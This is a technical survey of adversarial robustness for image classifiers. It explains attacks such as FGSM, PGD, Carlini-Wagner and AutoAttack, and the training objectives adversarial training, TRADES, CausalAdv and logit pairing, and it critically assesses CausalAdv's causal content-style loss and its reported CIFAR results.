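# Adversarial distribution alignment and style-invariant representation learning as training objectives for robust classifiers

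## Adversarial examples, adversarial training, and the split into content and style

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, to make a classifier get it wrong. For neural networks that classify images, the change can be too small for a person to see. The defence with the best record is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples while the network trains and training on them. A newer group of methods divides the causes of an image into content, which determines its label, and style, such as lighting or texture, which does not. On this view, a network is easy to fool because it relies on style, and each method adds terms based on this view to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Whether those terms give more robustness than standard adversarial training depends heavily on which attack is used for testing and which network is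 used for comparison.

### What counts as a small change

Croce and Hein (2020) formally define adversarial examples in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. If it classifies an image x correctly, an adversarial example at x is a valid image within a distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class.

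The distance and ε matter most here. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single colour value. The usual limit, ε, is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by at most 8 steps up or down. Some papers write the limit as 0.031, which is slightly smaller. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the Euclidean length of the whole change.

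Either norm approximates "looks the same to a person", which is hard to write as a test a program can run. Neither norm accounts for rotations and deformations of the image. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) explains that a white-box attacker has the network's architecture, weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The accuracies below are for white-box attacks, except for one component of AutoAttack.

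### Four attacks

Most attacks start from the loss used in training, usually cross-entropy. If the network gives the true class a probability p, the cross-entropy is −log p, which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, threw away everything but its sign, and moved each value by the full ε in that direction:

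x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true label and L for the loss. With an ε of 0.25, this raised a shallow classifier's error rate to 99.9% on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It commonly starts from a random point within the limit and clips the image back to the limit after each step. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy can fall to 0% under this attack, as *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) notes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using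 only gradients would find images with much higher loss.

Carlini and Wagner's attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network choose the attacker's target class. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times any lead that another class still has over the target. The attack measures this lead in logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and uses a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. Some tables of results use "CW" for a hybrid attack. Mądry and colleagues, for example, took PGD steps within a fixed limit but used the Carlini-Wagner loss.

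AutoAttack is now the common yardstick. Croce and Hein built it because PGD can fail, for which they blamed its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. It runs four attacks with settings that nobody tunes:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that picks its own step size;
- the same procedure on a margin loss that does not change when someone rescales the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change;
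- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, is therefore never higher under AutoAttack than under its strongest component.

### The two standard training objectives

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

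min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over images and labels. The formula is attractive because no allowed attack could succeed if the loss were small for every allowed change. For a deep network, though, computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with seven steps of PGD and trained on the resulting images instead of the originals. Because the maximum is only approximated, there is evidence that the trained network is robust but no proof.

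On CIFAR-10, their wide network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% of images attacked with PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Training against PGD hurt small networks more, and some of them ended up assigning every image to the same class.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses the error under attack as the sum of the natural error, on unmodified images, and the boundary error, the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. A toy example shows the trade-off between the two, using points on a line whose true label flips from one interval of length ε to the next. The ideal classifier makes no mistakes on the clean points, but an attacker can fool it on every one of them.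 A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Their method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term. The second term needs a measure of how far apart two predictions are, and in practice that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of class probabilities p and q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero when the lists agree and positive otherwise. If the network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 on the natural image, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the attacked one, the divergence is about 0.23. Cross-entropy is a special case: it is the KL divergence from a list that puts all its probability on the true class. With f(x) for the network's probabilities on x, the TRADES loss for one image is

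CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The first term is cross-entropy on the natural image. The second term penalizes the divergence between the predictions on the natural image x and on x′, the nearby image where the predictions differ most, and does not use the label. PGD searches for x′ starting from x plus a little noise, because at x itself the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The weight β is usually 6 on CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026) still uses that value for its TRADES baseline.

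TRADES already aligns a network's outputs on natural and attacked images without a causal graph. A causal method that also aligns outputs needs to be compared with TRADES to show that its causal part helps.

The weight β also matters. With β at 1, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD-20. With β at 6, they measured 84.92% and 56.61%. Since raising β alone added about seven points of robust accuracy and removed nearly four points of clean accuracy, a new loss term that moves both numbers in those directions may do no more than a larger β would. The choice of attack matters even more. The same β = 6 network kept 81.24% accuracy under the paper's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, about 25 points above its PGD-20 figure. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published models, it reduced the accuracy of TRADES to 53.08% at a perturbation limit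 of 0.031, and that of the model of Mądry and colleagues to 44.04% at 8/255.

### Causes, interventions and spurious correlation

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. An intervention changes a variable from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. Heating a room moves the needle of its thermometer, but pushing the needle by hand does not warm the room, so the arrow points from the temperature to the needle. A hard intervention fixes the variable at a chosen value, while a soft one changes the rule that determines its value.

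Two variables can be correlated even though neither causes the other. Such a correlation is spurious and may vanish or reverse when circumstances change. It can arise because both variables share a cause or, less familiarly, because we look only at cases where an effect of both has occurred.

The second source is the one at work in the basic graph for images. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, group all the causes of an image that bear on its label into a content variable and all the others into a style variable:

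style → image ← content → label

Content and style are independent in this graph, and style has no arrow to the label. Intervening on style alone, for example by dimming the light on a cat, changes the image but not the label. The graph is based on background knowledge about how images arise and was not learned from data.

Now suppose that a classifier receives an image that is the sum of content and style, where each is an independent coin flip, 0 or 1, and the label equals the content. Without the image, knowing the style gives no information about the label. But when the image is 1, the label must be 1 if the style is 0, and 0 if the style is 1. Style and label are then perfectly negatively correlated, although neither affects the other.

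The same toy example shows the limits of the argument. When the image is 0 or 2, the image alone determines the content, so the style adds no information. The graph allows style and label to be correlated given the image, but the strength of that correlation depends on how uncertain the content remains given the image. For a sharp photograph of a cat, there may be very little uncertainty. The graph does not fit the more familiar worry that cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass. In that case, background and label are correlated across the whole data set, so content and style are not independent, and the graph would need another arrow or a common cause.

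*CausalAdv* adds the attacker's perturbation to the graph and argues that a network fitting the correlation between style and label does well on ordinary test images but fails once an attacker changes that correlation.

### A linear example

A score with two inputs is enough to show the intuition. Let

score = content + 5 × style

and let a positive score mean "cat". An image with content 1 and style 0.1 scores 1.5. An attacker who may shift each input by up to 0.3 lowers both, to 0.7 and −0.2, and the score becomes 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3. The shift has taken off 1.8, of which 1.5 came through the style weight, and the sign has flipped. Set the style weight to zero and the same attack leaves a score of 0.7, still a cat.

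Goodfellow and colleagues showed that when each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst such change moves a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of pixels, that sum can be large even when every weight is small.

The example illustrates the idea but does not prove that real attacks act on style. Its attacker is given two inputs already labelled "content" and "style", whereas a real attacker changes pixels, and the attack's formula does not sort pixel changes into those two kinds. Swapping the labels would not change the calculation. The classifier was fragile because it put a large weight on an input that normally varies little.

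Deep networks are not linear either, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the target class's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with correlations above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the FGSM direction crosses more of a network's linear pieces than a random direction does, and argues that this refutes the linear explanation. The findings can both be true, because a logit's slope can change slightly at many points along a line while the logit stays nearly linear overall.

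### How a defence can look better than it is

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had come with adaptive tests by their own authors. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so it is a minimum test. They also observed that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, which is directly relevant to losses that add a term to adversarial training.

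Gradient obfuscation happens when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. PGD then fails because it has no useful direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist close to the input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this in seven of nine defences from a single conference, but not in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Their warning signs include a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can show none of these signs and still obfuscate gradients.

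In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising late in adversarial training while robust accuracy on test images falls. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% at the end of training. A method evaluated at its best checkpoint can therefore beat a baseline evaluated at its last one by eight points, even if its loss function is no better.

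Adversarial training has held up longer than most other defenses under this kind of scrutiny. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

Losses based on the content-style split, or on a similar idea, differ in what they keep constant. Some align the network's predictions or features on natural images with those on attacked images, or align them with targets with the background evidence removed. Others penalise sensitivity to style changes, compress the representation under a causal penalty, or use a generative model to separate content from style.

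## Aligning adversarial and natural label distributions given style: CausalAdv

*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Causality* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) derives a training loss from its graph of content and style. The method, CausalAdv, trains a network so that, for any given style, the relation between image and label is the same on natural and attacked images. The 2021 preprint calls the method adversarial distribution alignment, while the 2022 ICLR version renames it and changes part of the loss. Some of the reported results are identical in both versions although the loss changed, which makes them harder to interpret.

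### An attack as an intervention

The basic graph has no attacker in it. Zhang and colleagues add the perturbation, the network's parameters θ and the attacked image:

natural image, label, θ → perturbation

natural image, perturbation → attacked image

A white-box attack uses all three causes of the perturbation. Deleting the arrow from θ to the perturbation gives a black-box attack. Deleting the arrow from the natural image instead gives a universal perturbation, a single change that an attacker adds to every image.

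A rule computes the perturbation from its causes and some randomness, such as PGD's random starting point. A hard intervention that fixes the perturbation at zero gives the natural distribution. A soft intervention replaces the rule with one that picks the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the resulting images and labels form the adversarial distribution. Because this rule depends on θ, each training step also changes the adversarial distribution.

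So far, the graph describes only ordinary adversarial training, whose inner maximization uses the same rule. CausalAdv differs in its assumptions about style.

### What an attack changes once the style is given

The probability of a label Y given an image x is an average over the styles s that the image might have:

P(Y | x) = Σₛ P(Y | x, s) · P(s | x)

Suppose the lighting in an image is equally likely to be bright or dim, and the label is "cat" with probability 0.9 in bright light and 0.7 in dim light. Then P(cat | x) is 0.8. An attack could change this probability by changing how likely each lighting style is or how likely the label is within each style.

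In the ICLR version, Zhang and colleagues argue that style hardly changes under attack, so the difference between the two distributions must lie in P(Y | x, s). In the preprint, they reach the same conclusion differently, allowing the attack to change the style but holding that only P(Y | x, s) needs aligning. They also argue there that attacks must work by modifying factors irrelevant to the label, since otherwise the attacks would fool people too. That intuition is in tension with the assumption in the later ICLR version that style hardly changes.

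An attack can change P(Y | x, s) without changing style. Suppose each animal's image is a single number, 0.2 for every cat and −0.2 for every dog, and style does not vary. An attacker who can shift the number by 0.3 moves the cats to −0.1 and the dogs to 0.1. A positive number now indicates a dog instead of a cat, because the attacker used the label to choose the shift, not a correlation between style and label. The expansion over styles gives a reason to make predictions agree on natural and attacked images, but it does not show that reliance on style is what makes networks fragile.

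The preprint also assumes that attacked images as a whole have nearly the same distribution as natural ones because people cannot see the difference, which is weak evidence. The appendix of the ICLR version cites a detector that finds adversarial examples with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Such a detector can work only if the distributions differ.

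### The alignment objective and its four cross-entropy terms

Writing x′ for the attacked image, P for the natural distribution and P_θ for the adversarial one, the objective is

min over θ of d( P(Y | x), P_θ(Y | x′) ) + λ · averageₛ d( P(Y | x, s), P_θ(Y | x′, s) )

Here d measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the style term. Comparing the label distributions within each style is stricter than comparing their averages across styles. In the lighting example, an attack that moved the two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.7 to 1.0 and 0.6 would leave the average at 0.8, so only the comparison within each style would detect the change.

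The objective conditions on style, not content. The data contain images and labels but no observations of content, which appears only as a node in the graph and, later, as a name for the network's logits.

Nobody can compute P_θ(Y | x′) directly either, so Zhang and colleagues replace the objective with one a network can minimise. They take d to be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, and use the network's own predictions as an intermediate point. The distance between the natural and adversarial label distributions is at most the sum of their distances from those predictions, provided that all three distributions refer to the same image. If x is a natural image and x′ its attacked version, the network may predict different things for them, so the sum must also include the distance between the two predictions, a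 distance of the kind TRADES penalises.

Pinsker's inequality then bounds each total variation distance by √(KL/2). In practice, Zhang and colleagues drop the square root and minimise the KL divergence itself, arguing that the two are close unless the divergence is extremely large. However, they can also differ substantially when the divergence is small. At a divergence of 0.02, the bound is 0.1, five times as large, and the divergence is smaller than the bound whenever it is between 0 and 0.5. The KL divergence is therefore a plausible substitute for the bound, but it is no longer an upper limit on the distance.

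With the true label as the target, each KL divergence becomes a cross-entropy. Let f be the usual classifier, ŝ(x) the network's estimate of the style of x, and g a second classifier, or head, that predicts the label from ŝ. The ICLR version has one more weight, β, which the experiments fix at 1. The loss for one image is then

CE(f(x′), y) + γ · CE(f(x), y) + λ · [ CE(g(ŝ(x′)), y) + CE(g(ŝ(x)), y) ]

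So the network has to predict the label once from its logits and once from its style estimate, for both the attacked and the natural image.

Setting γ and λ to zero leaves the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which is the loss of Mądry and colleagues. CausalAdv-M, where M stands for Madry, keeps γ at zero and adds the style terms. Replacing the label in CE(f(x′), y) with the network's prediction on the natural image, while keeping γ above zero and λ at zero, gives TRADES, the loss of Zhang and colleagues. The match is exact only if that prediction is treated as a fixed target. Otherwise the cross-entropy includes the prediction's entropy, which the KL divergence in TRADES does not. CausalAdv-T adds the style terms to the TRADES form of the loss. Each variant thus differs from its baseline only in the style terms, which makes the comparison a good way to find out what those terms do. *CausAdv*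 (2024), a similarly named method for detecting adversarial examples, accordingly classes CausalAdv as a variant of adversarial training.

The preprint used a different style term, a cross-entropy between the style head's predictions on the natural and attacked images, which aligned the two predictions directly. In the ICLR version, the predictions agree only to the extent that both match the correct label.

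### Where the style estimate comes from

A network such as ResNet-18 turns an image into a feature vector R, usually of 512 numbers, and a last layer with weight matrix W_c turns R into ten logits, W_c R. Zhang and colleagues use the logits as their estimate of content. For style they use a second matrix, W_s, whose rows are orthogonal to those of W_c, so that W_s R contains the part of R that does not affect the logits. The ten rows of W_c span at most ten dimensions, which leaves at least 502 of the 512 for style.

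"Style" here means whatever the label layer does not use, with no reference to lighting, texture or background. If that layer changes during training, the style changes too.

One image might be compatible with many styles, and averaging over all of them is impossible. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the style estimate follows a normal distribution centred on μ = W_s R, and they add random noise to μ to simulate different styles.

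The graph requires content and style to be independent, and a lemma in the paper connects independence with orthogonality. Ordinary orthogonality is not enough, because if two features rise and fall together, a content estimate that uses only one and a style estimate that uses only the other are orthogonal but still correlated. The lemma in the ICLR version therefore defines orthogonality relative to the covariance of the features. It also assumes that the features are normally distributed, which can be only approximately true of the last features of a ResNet-18, because they are averages of non-negative numbers.

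### The upper bound, worked for two classes

Training would normally require many noisy samples of the style for every image. For a linear style head, a formula avoids the sampling. Let w_j be the head's weights for class j, y the true class and σ² the variance of the noise. Then

average of CE(g(ŝ), y) ≤ log Σⱼ exp( (w_j − w_y)·μ + (σ²/2) · ‖w_j − w_y‖² )

It follows from Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average) and the known closed form for the average of the exponential of a normal variable, which gives the σ²/2 part. In a related step, the preprint took the average of 1/Z to equal 1 divided by the average of Z, which is false in general. The ICLR version uses the inequality instead.

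With two classes, suppose the true class's margin, (w_y − w_j)·μ, is 2. Without noise, the head gives the label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88. If the variance is 0.5 and the squared distance between the two weight vectors is 4, the extra term is half their product, 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. This cuts the margin from 2 to 1, and the probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31.

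The 0.73 is best read as a penalised score, because the same calculation gives about 0.05 for the wrong class and the two do not add up to 1.

The formula also shows that, if the variance is fixed, a network could lower this loss by strengthening the label information in the style features, up to the point where the noise no longer matters. Doubling the style features μ doubles the margin to 4 and leaves the penalty at 1. Doubling the head's weights also doubles the margin, but it quadruples the penalty to 4, which cancels the margin.

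### What the style terms reward

CausalAdv's style terms train a second head to predict the label from the style part, and the loss falls as that head improves. This encourages the style part to carry label information, although the causal story might suggest removing that information so that the classifier cannot rely on it.

In the graph, style and label are independent unless we condition on the image. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a head given only an accurate estimate of style could not exceed 10% accuracy. To the extent that the style head does better, its input is not style as the graph defines it. Its success would also conflict with the independence that the orthogonal matrices were supposed to secure, because if the logits and the style estimate each predicted the label with high accuracy, knowing one would largely determine the other.

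Zhang and colleagues partly answer this. They want to keep the association between style and label but make it the same in attacked data as in natural data, so that an attacker gains nothing by changing style. This requires a model of the association. The preprint's style term fits this reasoning well, since it compared the style head's outputs on natural and attacked images. The four-term loss fits it less well, because a correct label is a fixed target unrelated to style.

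A more ordinary possible explanation is that the second head extends supervision under attack beyond the ten or so directions that the label layer uses, which are the only ones the usual loss puts pressure on. Supervising the other directions might help whether or not they have anything to do with style. A control with a second head but no causal construction would be needed to tell the explanations apart.

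### Results against Madry and TRADES

Zhang and colleagues trained every method for 120 epochs on 10-step PGD attacks. Their main tests on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-34-10, a wide residual network, at the usual limit of 8/255. These are the accuracies, in per cent, at the best checkpoint. CW-20 is the 20-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 | AutoAttack |
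|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Madry | 83.56 | 51.92 | 51.00 | – |
| ResNet-18 | CausalAdv-M | 80.42 | 54.44 | 52.51 | – |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.39 | 53.64 | 51.39 | – |
| ResNet-18 | CausalAdv-T | 81.22 | 54.55 | 52.95 | – |
| WRN-34-10 | Madry | 86.63 | 53.65 | 53.58 | 49.58 |
| WRN-34-10 | CausalAdv-M | 85.24 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 51.56 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.32 | 56.69 | 54.87 | 52.46 |
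| WRN-34-10 | CausalAdv-T | 84.19 | 57.36 | 55.75 | 54.09 |

On ResNet-18, CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points over Madry under PGD-20 and loses 3.1 points of clean accuracy. TRADES, which has no style terms, gains 1.7 points and loses 2.2, so most of CausalAdv-M's robustness gain over Madry is available without those terms. The authors suggest that clean accuracy fell because style is harder to model on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where the preprint's version of the method slightly raised both clean and robust accuracy.

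The comparison of CausalAdv-T with TRADES is more favourable. The gain under PGD-20 is smaller, at 0.9 points, but the gain under CW-20 is 1.6 points, and clean accuracy falls by less than 0.2 points. Increasing β in TRADES would normally reduce clean accuracy by more than that, so the gain does not look like just the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

The AutoAttack results are the best evidence in the paper. On WRN-34-10, the style terms add 2.0 points to Madry and 1.6 to TRADES, so the gains persist under a stronger attack than PGD-20. CausalAdv does not outperform every other method, however. The preprint lists accuracies under AutoAttack of 56.29% for MART, another variant of adversarial training, and 53.74% for a variant called HE, but gives no training details for either.

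It is unclear whether the AutoAttack figures were obtained with the four-term loss. Between the preprint and the ICLR version, the ResNet-18 results changed along with the loss. For example, the M variant's PGD-20 accuracy rose from 53.02% to 54.44%, while the Madry baseline stayed at 51.92%. But the WRN-34-10 results, including AutoAttack, are the same in both versions to two decimal places. Perhaps the formula changed but the code for those runs did not, or perhaps the WRN-34-10 networks were never retrained.

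In the preprint's ResNet-18 runs, the M variant's lead over Madry in PGD-20 accuracy was 1.1 points at the best checkpoint and 5.6 at the last, where the M variant scored 52.02% and Madry 46.38%. The T variant scored 54.16% at the last checkpoint and TRADES 52.80%. Zhang and colleagues also trained for 200 epochs to check that the method had not merely delayed robust overfitting. Madry's accuracy fell to about 44% and the M variant's to about 50%.

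The style terms seem to reduce robust overfitting on ResNet-18, although early stopping is a much simpler remedy. On WRN-34-10, the effect depends on the variant. Between the best and last checkpoints, CausalAdv-M lost 3.4 points compared with 4.4 for Madry, and CausalAdv-T lost 2.2 compared with 4.7 for TRADES.

### CIFAR-100 and the choice of λ

Results on CIFAR-100 follow a similar pattern, with lower accuracies. One appendix table repeats the CIFAR-10 results in its CIFAR-100 columns, so the figures here come from a sweep over λ, at the value the authors say they used. CausalAdv-M reached 27.62% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 25.15% for Madry, but its clean accuracy was 54.07%, compared with 55.98%. CausalAdv-T reached 28.57% under PGD-20, compared with 27.91% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 53.17%, compared with 53.85%.

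The authors conclude from the sweep that both variants are relatively insensitive to λ. The results support this for CausalAdv-M on CIFAR-10, where PGD-20 accuracy stays between 53.16% and 54.44% as λ goes from 0.2 to 2, but less so for CausalAdv-T. At a λ of 1.5, CausalAdv-T only equals TRADES under PGD-20 and has 3.3 points less clean accuracy, and at 2 it is worse on both, with 74.42% clean and 52.07% under attack. On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 0.2 to 2 lowers CausalAdv-M's clean accuracy from 54.68% to 48.40% and raises its PGD-20 accuracy only from 27.32% to 28.52%.

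For both variants, the main CIFAR-10 results use the λ with the highest PGD-20 accuracy in the sweep. The sweep reports test accuracy, and each baseline appears with a single setting. Picking the best of five values could account for a noticeable part of the 0.9-point difference from TRADES.

A separate table shows that CausalAdv-T can beat TRADES on clean and robust accuracy together, by 0.3 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. But the CausalAdv-T rows match different settings in the sweep, a λ of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, and neither is the paper's standard value for that dataset.

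### How much of the gain follows from the derivation

The appendix allows a more direct test of the theory, because it reports what happens when the loss stays closer to the mathematics.

The bound on the style loss assumes a linear head, but the main results use a neural network as the head, for which the closed form no longer holds. With a linear head, CausalAdv-M scores 53.36% under PGD-20, compared with 54.44% with the network, and its lead over Madry shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.4. Under CW-20, the lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.4. The choice of head affects CausalAdv-T less: it scores 54.31% with the linear head and 54.55% with the network.

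Restoring the square roots from Pinsker's inequality has a similar effect. CausalAdv-M drops to 52.98% under PGD-20, only 1.1 points above Madry, although its CW-20 accuracy rises slightly, from 52.51% to 52.72%. CausalAdv-T drops from 54.55% to 54.12%. Zhang and colleagues present both comparisons as signs that the method tolerates different implementations, and every variant still beats its baseline. However, CausalAdv-M loses more than 40% of its PGD-20 gain when the head takes the form that the bound requires, and more than half when the square roots are restored.

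Another analysis compares robust accuracy across ten groups of test images, sorted by how far the prediction given style moved between the natural and the attacked image, measured by KL divergence. CausalAdv-M was more robust than Madry on images where the prediction moved a lot. This fits the paper's account, but almost any method that makes predictions more stable could produce the same result, since such a method has room to help where predictions are unstable.

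### The authors' tests for false robustness

Zhang and colleagues checked for gradient obfuscation using the warning signs from Athalye and colleagues. In the preprint, the M variant kept 56.69% accuracy under the one-step FGSM and 52.02% under PGD-20, so the iterative attack was stronger, as it should be without obfuscation. White-box PGD-20 was also stronger than a black-box version, under which the network kept 79.78% accuracy, but this is weak evidence against obfuscation. The network's clean accuracy was 79.83%, so the black-box attack fooled it on hardly any image it had classified correctly, and almost any white-box attack would have been stronger.

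They also built an adaptive attack by running PGD on CausalAdv's own training loss, including the style terms, instead of the usual cross-entropy. In the ICLR version, accuracy under this attack was 51.68%, which they took as confirmation that the robustness is real. But running standard PGD for longer, with 100 steps, lowered accuracy further to 48.05%, so the adaptive attack was not the strongest they tried.

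This is not surprising, because an attacker only needs to change the logits, which determine the predicted class. Adding the style head to the attack's objective directs part of the gradient toward outputs that do not affect the prediction. An adaptive attack in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues would be designed around how the defence might fail, for example by using other losses on the logits or many restarts.

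In the preprint, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy from 52.02% to 48.16%, which suggests that 20 steps were too few for the attack to converge on this network. The discussion of these checks gives no PGD-100 figure for Madry or TRADES on ResNet-18, so the baselines might lose less accuracy than CausalAdv under the longer attack, which would shrink its ResNet-18 gains. The AutoAttack results on WRN-34-10 reduce this concern, although there is doubt about which loss produced them.

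The baselines also have no error bars. Zhang and colleagues ran the WRN-34-10 experiments five times and left out the standard deviations because, they write, these hardly affect the results. That may well be right for a gain of two points under AutoAttack, but readers would need the standard deviations to judge gains under one point.

### A rerun by another group

In *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) adapted the public CausalAdv code and trained the model alongside three other causal models. Their CausalAdv ResNet-18 reached 80.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the original figure. Its robust accuracy averaged 45.4% over seven attacks (FGSM, four versions of PGD and two of Carlini and Wagner's attack). Four of the seven used an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, so the average is not comparable with the original PGD-20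 results. They also selected checkpoints by clean accuracy, which does not favour robustness.

CausalAdv came first among the four models. DICE, which masks pixels to separate causes from confounders and also trains on PGD examples, came second with 39.7%. The other two do not train on such examples, and one of them, CaaM, kept only 4.5%. The ranking therefore mostly reflects whether a model uses adversarial training. The rerun by Ness and colleagues confirms that CausalAdv works as adversarial training, but it does not measure what the style terms add because it did not include Madry or TRADES.

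Their measurements of how much of the image the style estimate contains are more revealing. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the style estimate and compared its error with that of a decoder given a constant input. On CIFAR-10, the style estimate reduced the error by about 1.5% and the content estimate reduced it by about 18%. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the style estimate reduced it by about 0.2%. They took the style estimate before adding the random noise, so the noise does not explain these small reductions.

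A second measure, distance correlation, is zero when two variables are independent and works for variables of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.09 between the image and the style estimate, the lowest of the four models. It was about 0.16 between the content and style estimates, so the two are close to independent, as the graph requires. But a style estimate that contained no information would also be independent of content. Ness and colleagues mention that earlier work on separating content from style counts this as a failure, though they leave open whether it is one here.

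Across the four models and three datasets, Ness and colleagues found that better separation of content and style correlated with a smaller loss of accuracy under attack (0.82), which they took as strong support for the causal idea. The correlation is based on twelve trained models, and a weak classifier can also lose little accuracy. CAMA, the model with the best separation, classified only 35.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 23.3% under attack, a loss of 12 points compared with 35 for CausalAdv. When they correlated separation with accuracy under attack instead, the correlation fell to 0.43 and was not statistically significant.

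With a nearly empty style estimate, it is unclear what CausalAdv's second head learns from. The estimate could be useless for reconstructing images and still predict classes well, because a label takes far less information to encode than an image. But its weak dependence on the logits suggests that it doesn't predict classes well either. Measuring the style head's accuracy on its own would settle this. If the accuracy is near 10%, the style terms can hardly be modelling an association between style and label, and the gains must come from something else. If it is well above 10%, the head is using label information that style, as the graph defines it, does not contain.

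## Aligning natural and adversarial examples without a causal graph

A network can learn to respond similarly to natural and attacked images without any assumptions about content or style. Methods that do this use the same data and attacks as CausalAdv, so they are the obvious ones to compare it with. Some compare each image with its own attacked version, and others compare the whole set of natural images with the whole set of attacked ones.

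### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that adversarial training leaves out useful information. The network learns that an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but nothing in the loss ties the attacked photograph to the one it came from. They therefore penalised the distance between the logits z of each image and those of its attacked version x′. For a batch of m images, the loss is

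J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖ z(xᵢ) − z(xᵢ′) ‖²

where J is the cross-entropy on an equal mix of natural and attacked images. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but is stricter. If the logits are (4, 1) on the natural image and (5, 2) on the attacked one, the class probabilities are the same and the KL divergence is zero, but the pairing penalty is 2.

Kannan and colleagues tested logit pairing on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with perturbations limited to 16/255. Their targeted attacks each aimed at a particular wrong class and took at most 10 steps. Accuracy under the worst of these attacks was 3.9% with adversarial training on the mixed batches and 27.9% with logit pairing.

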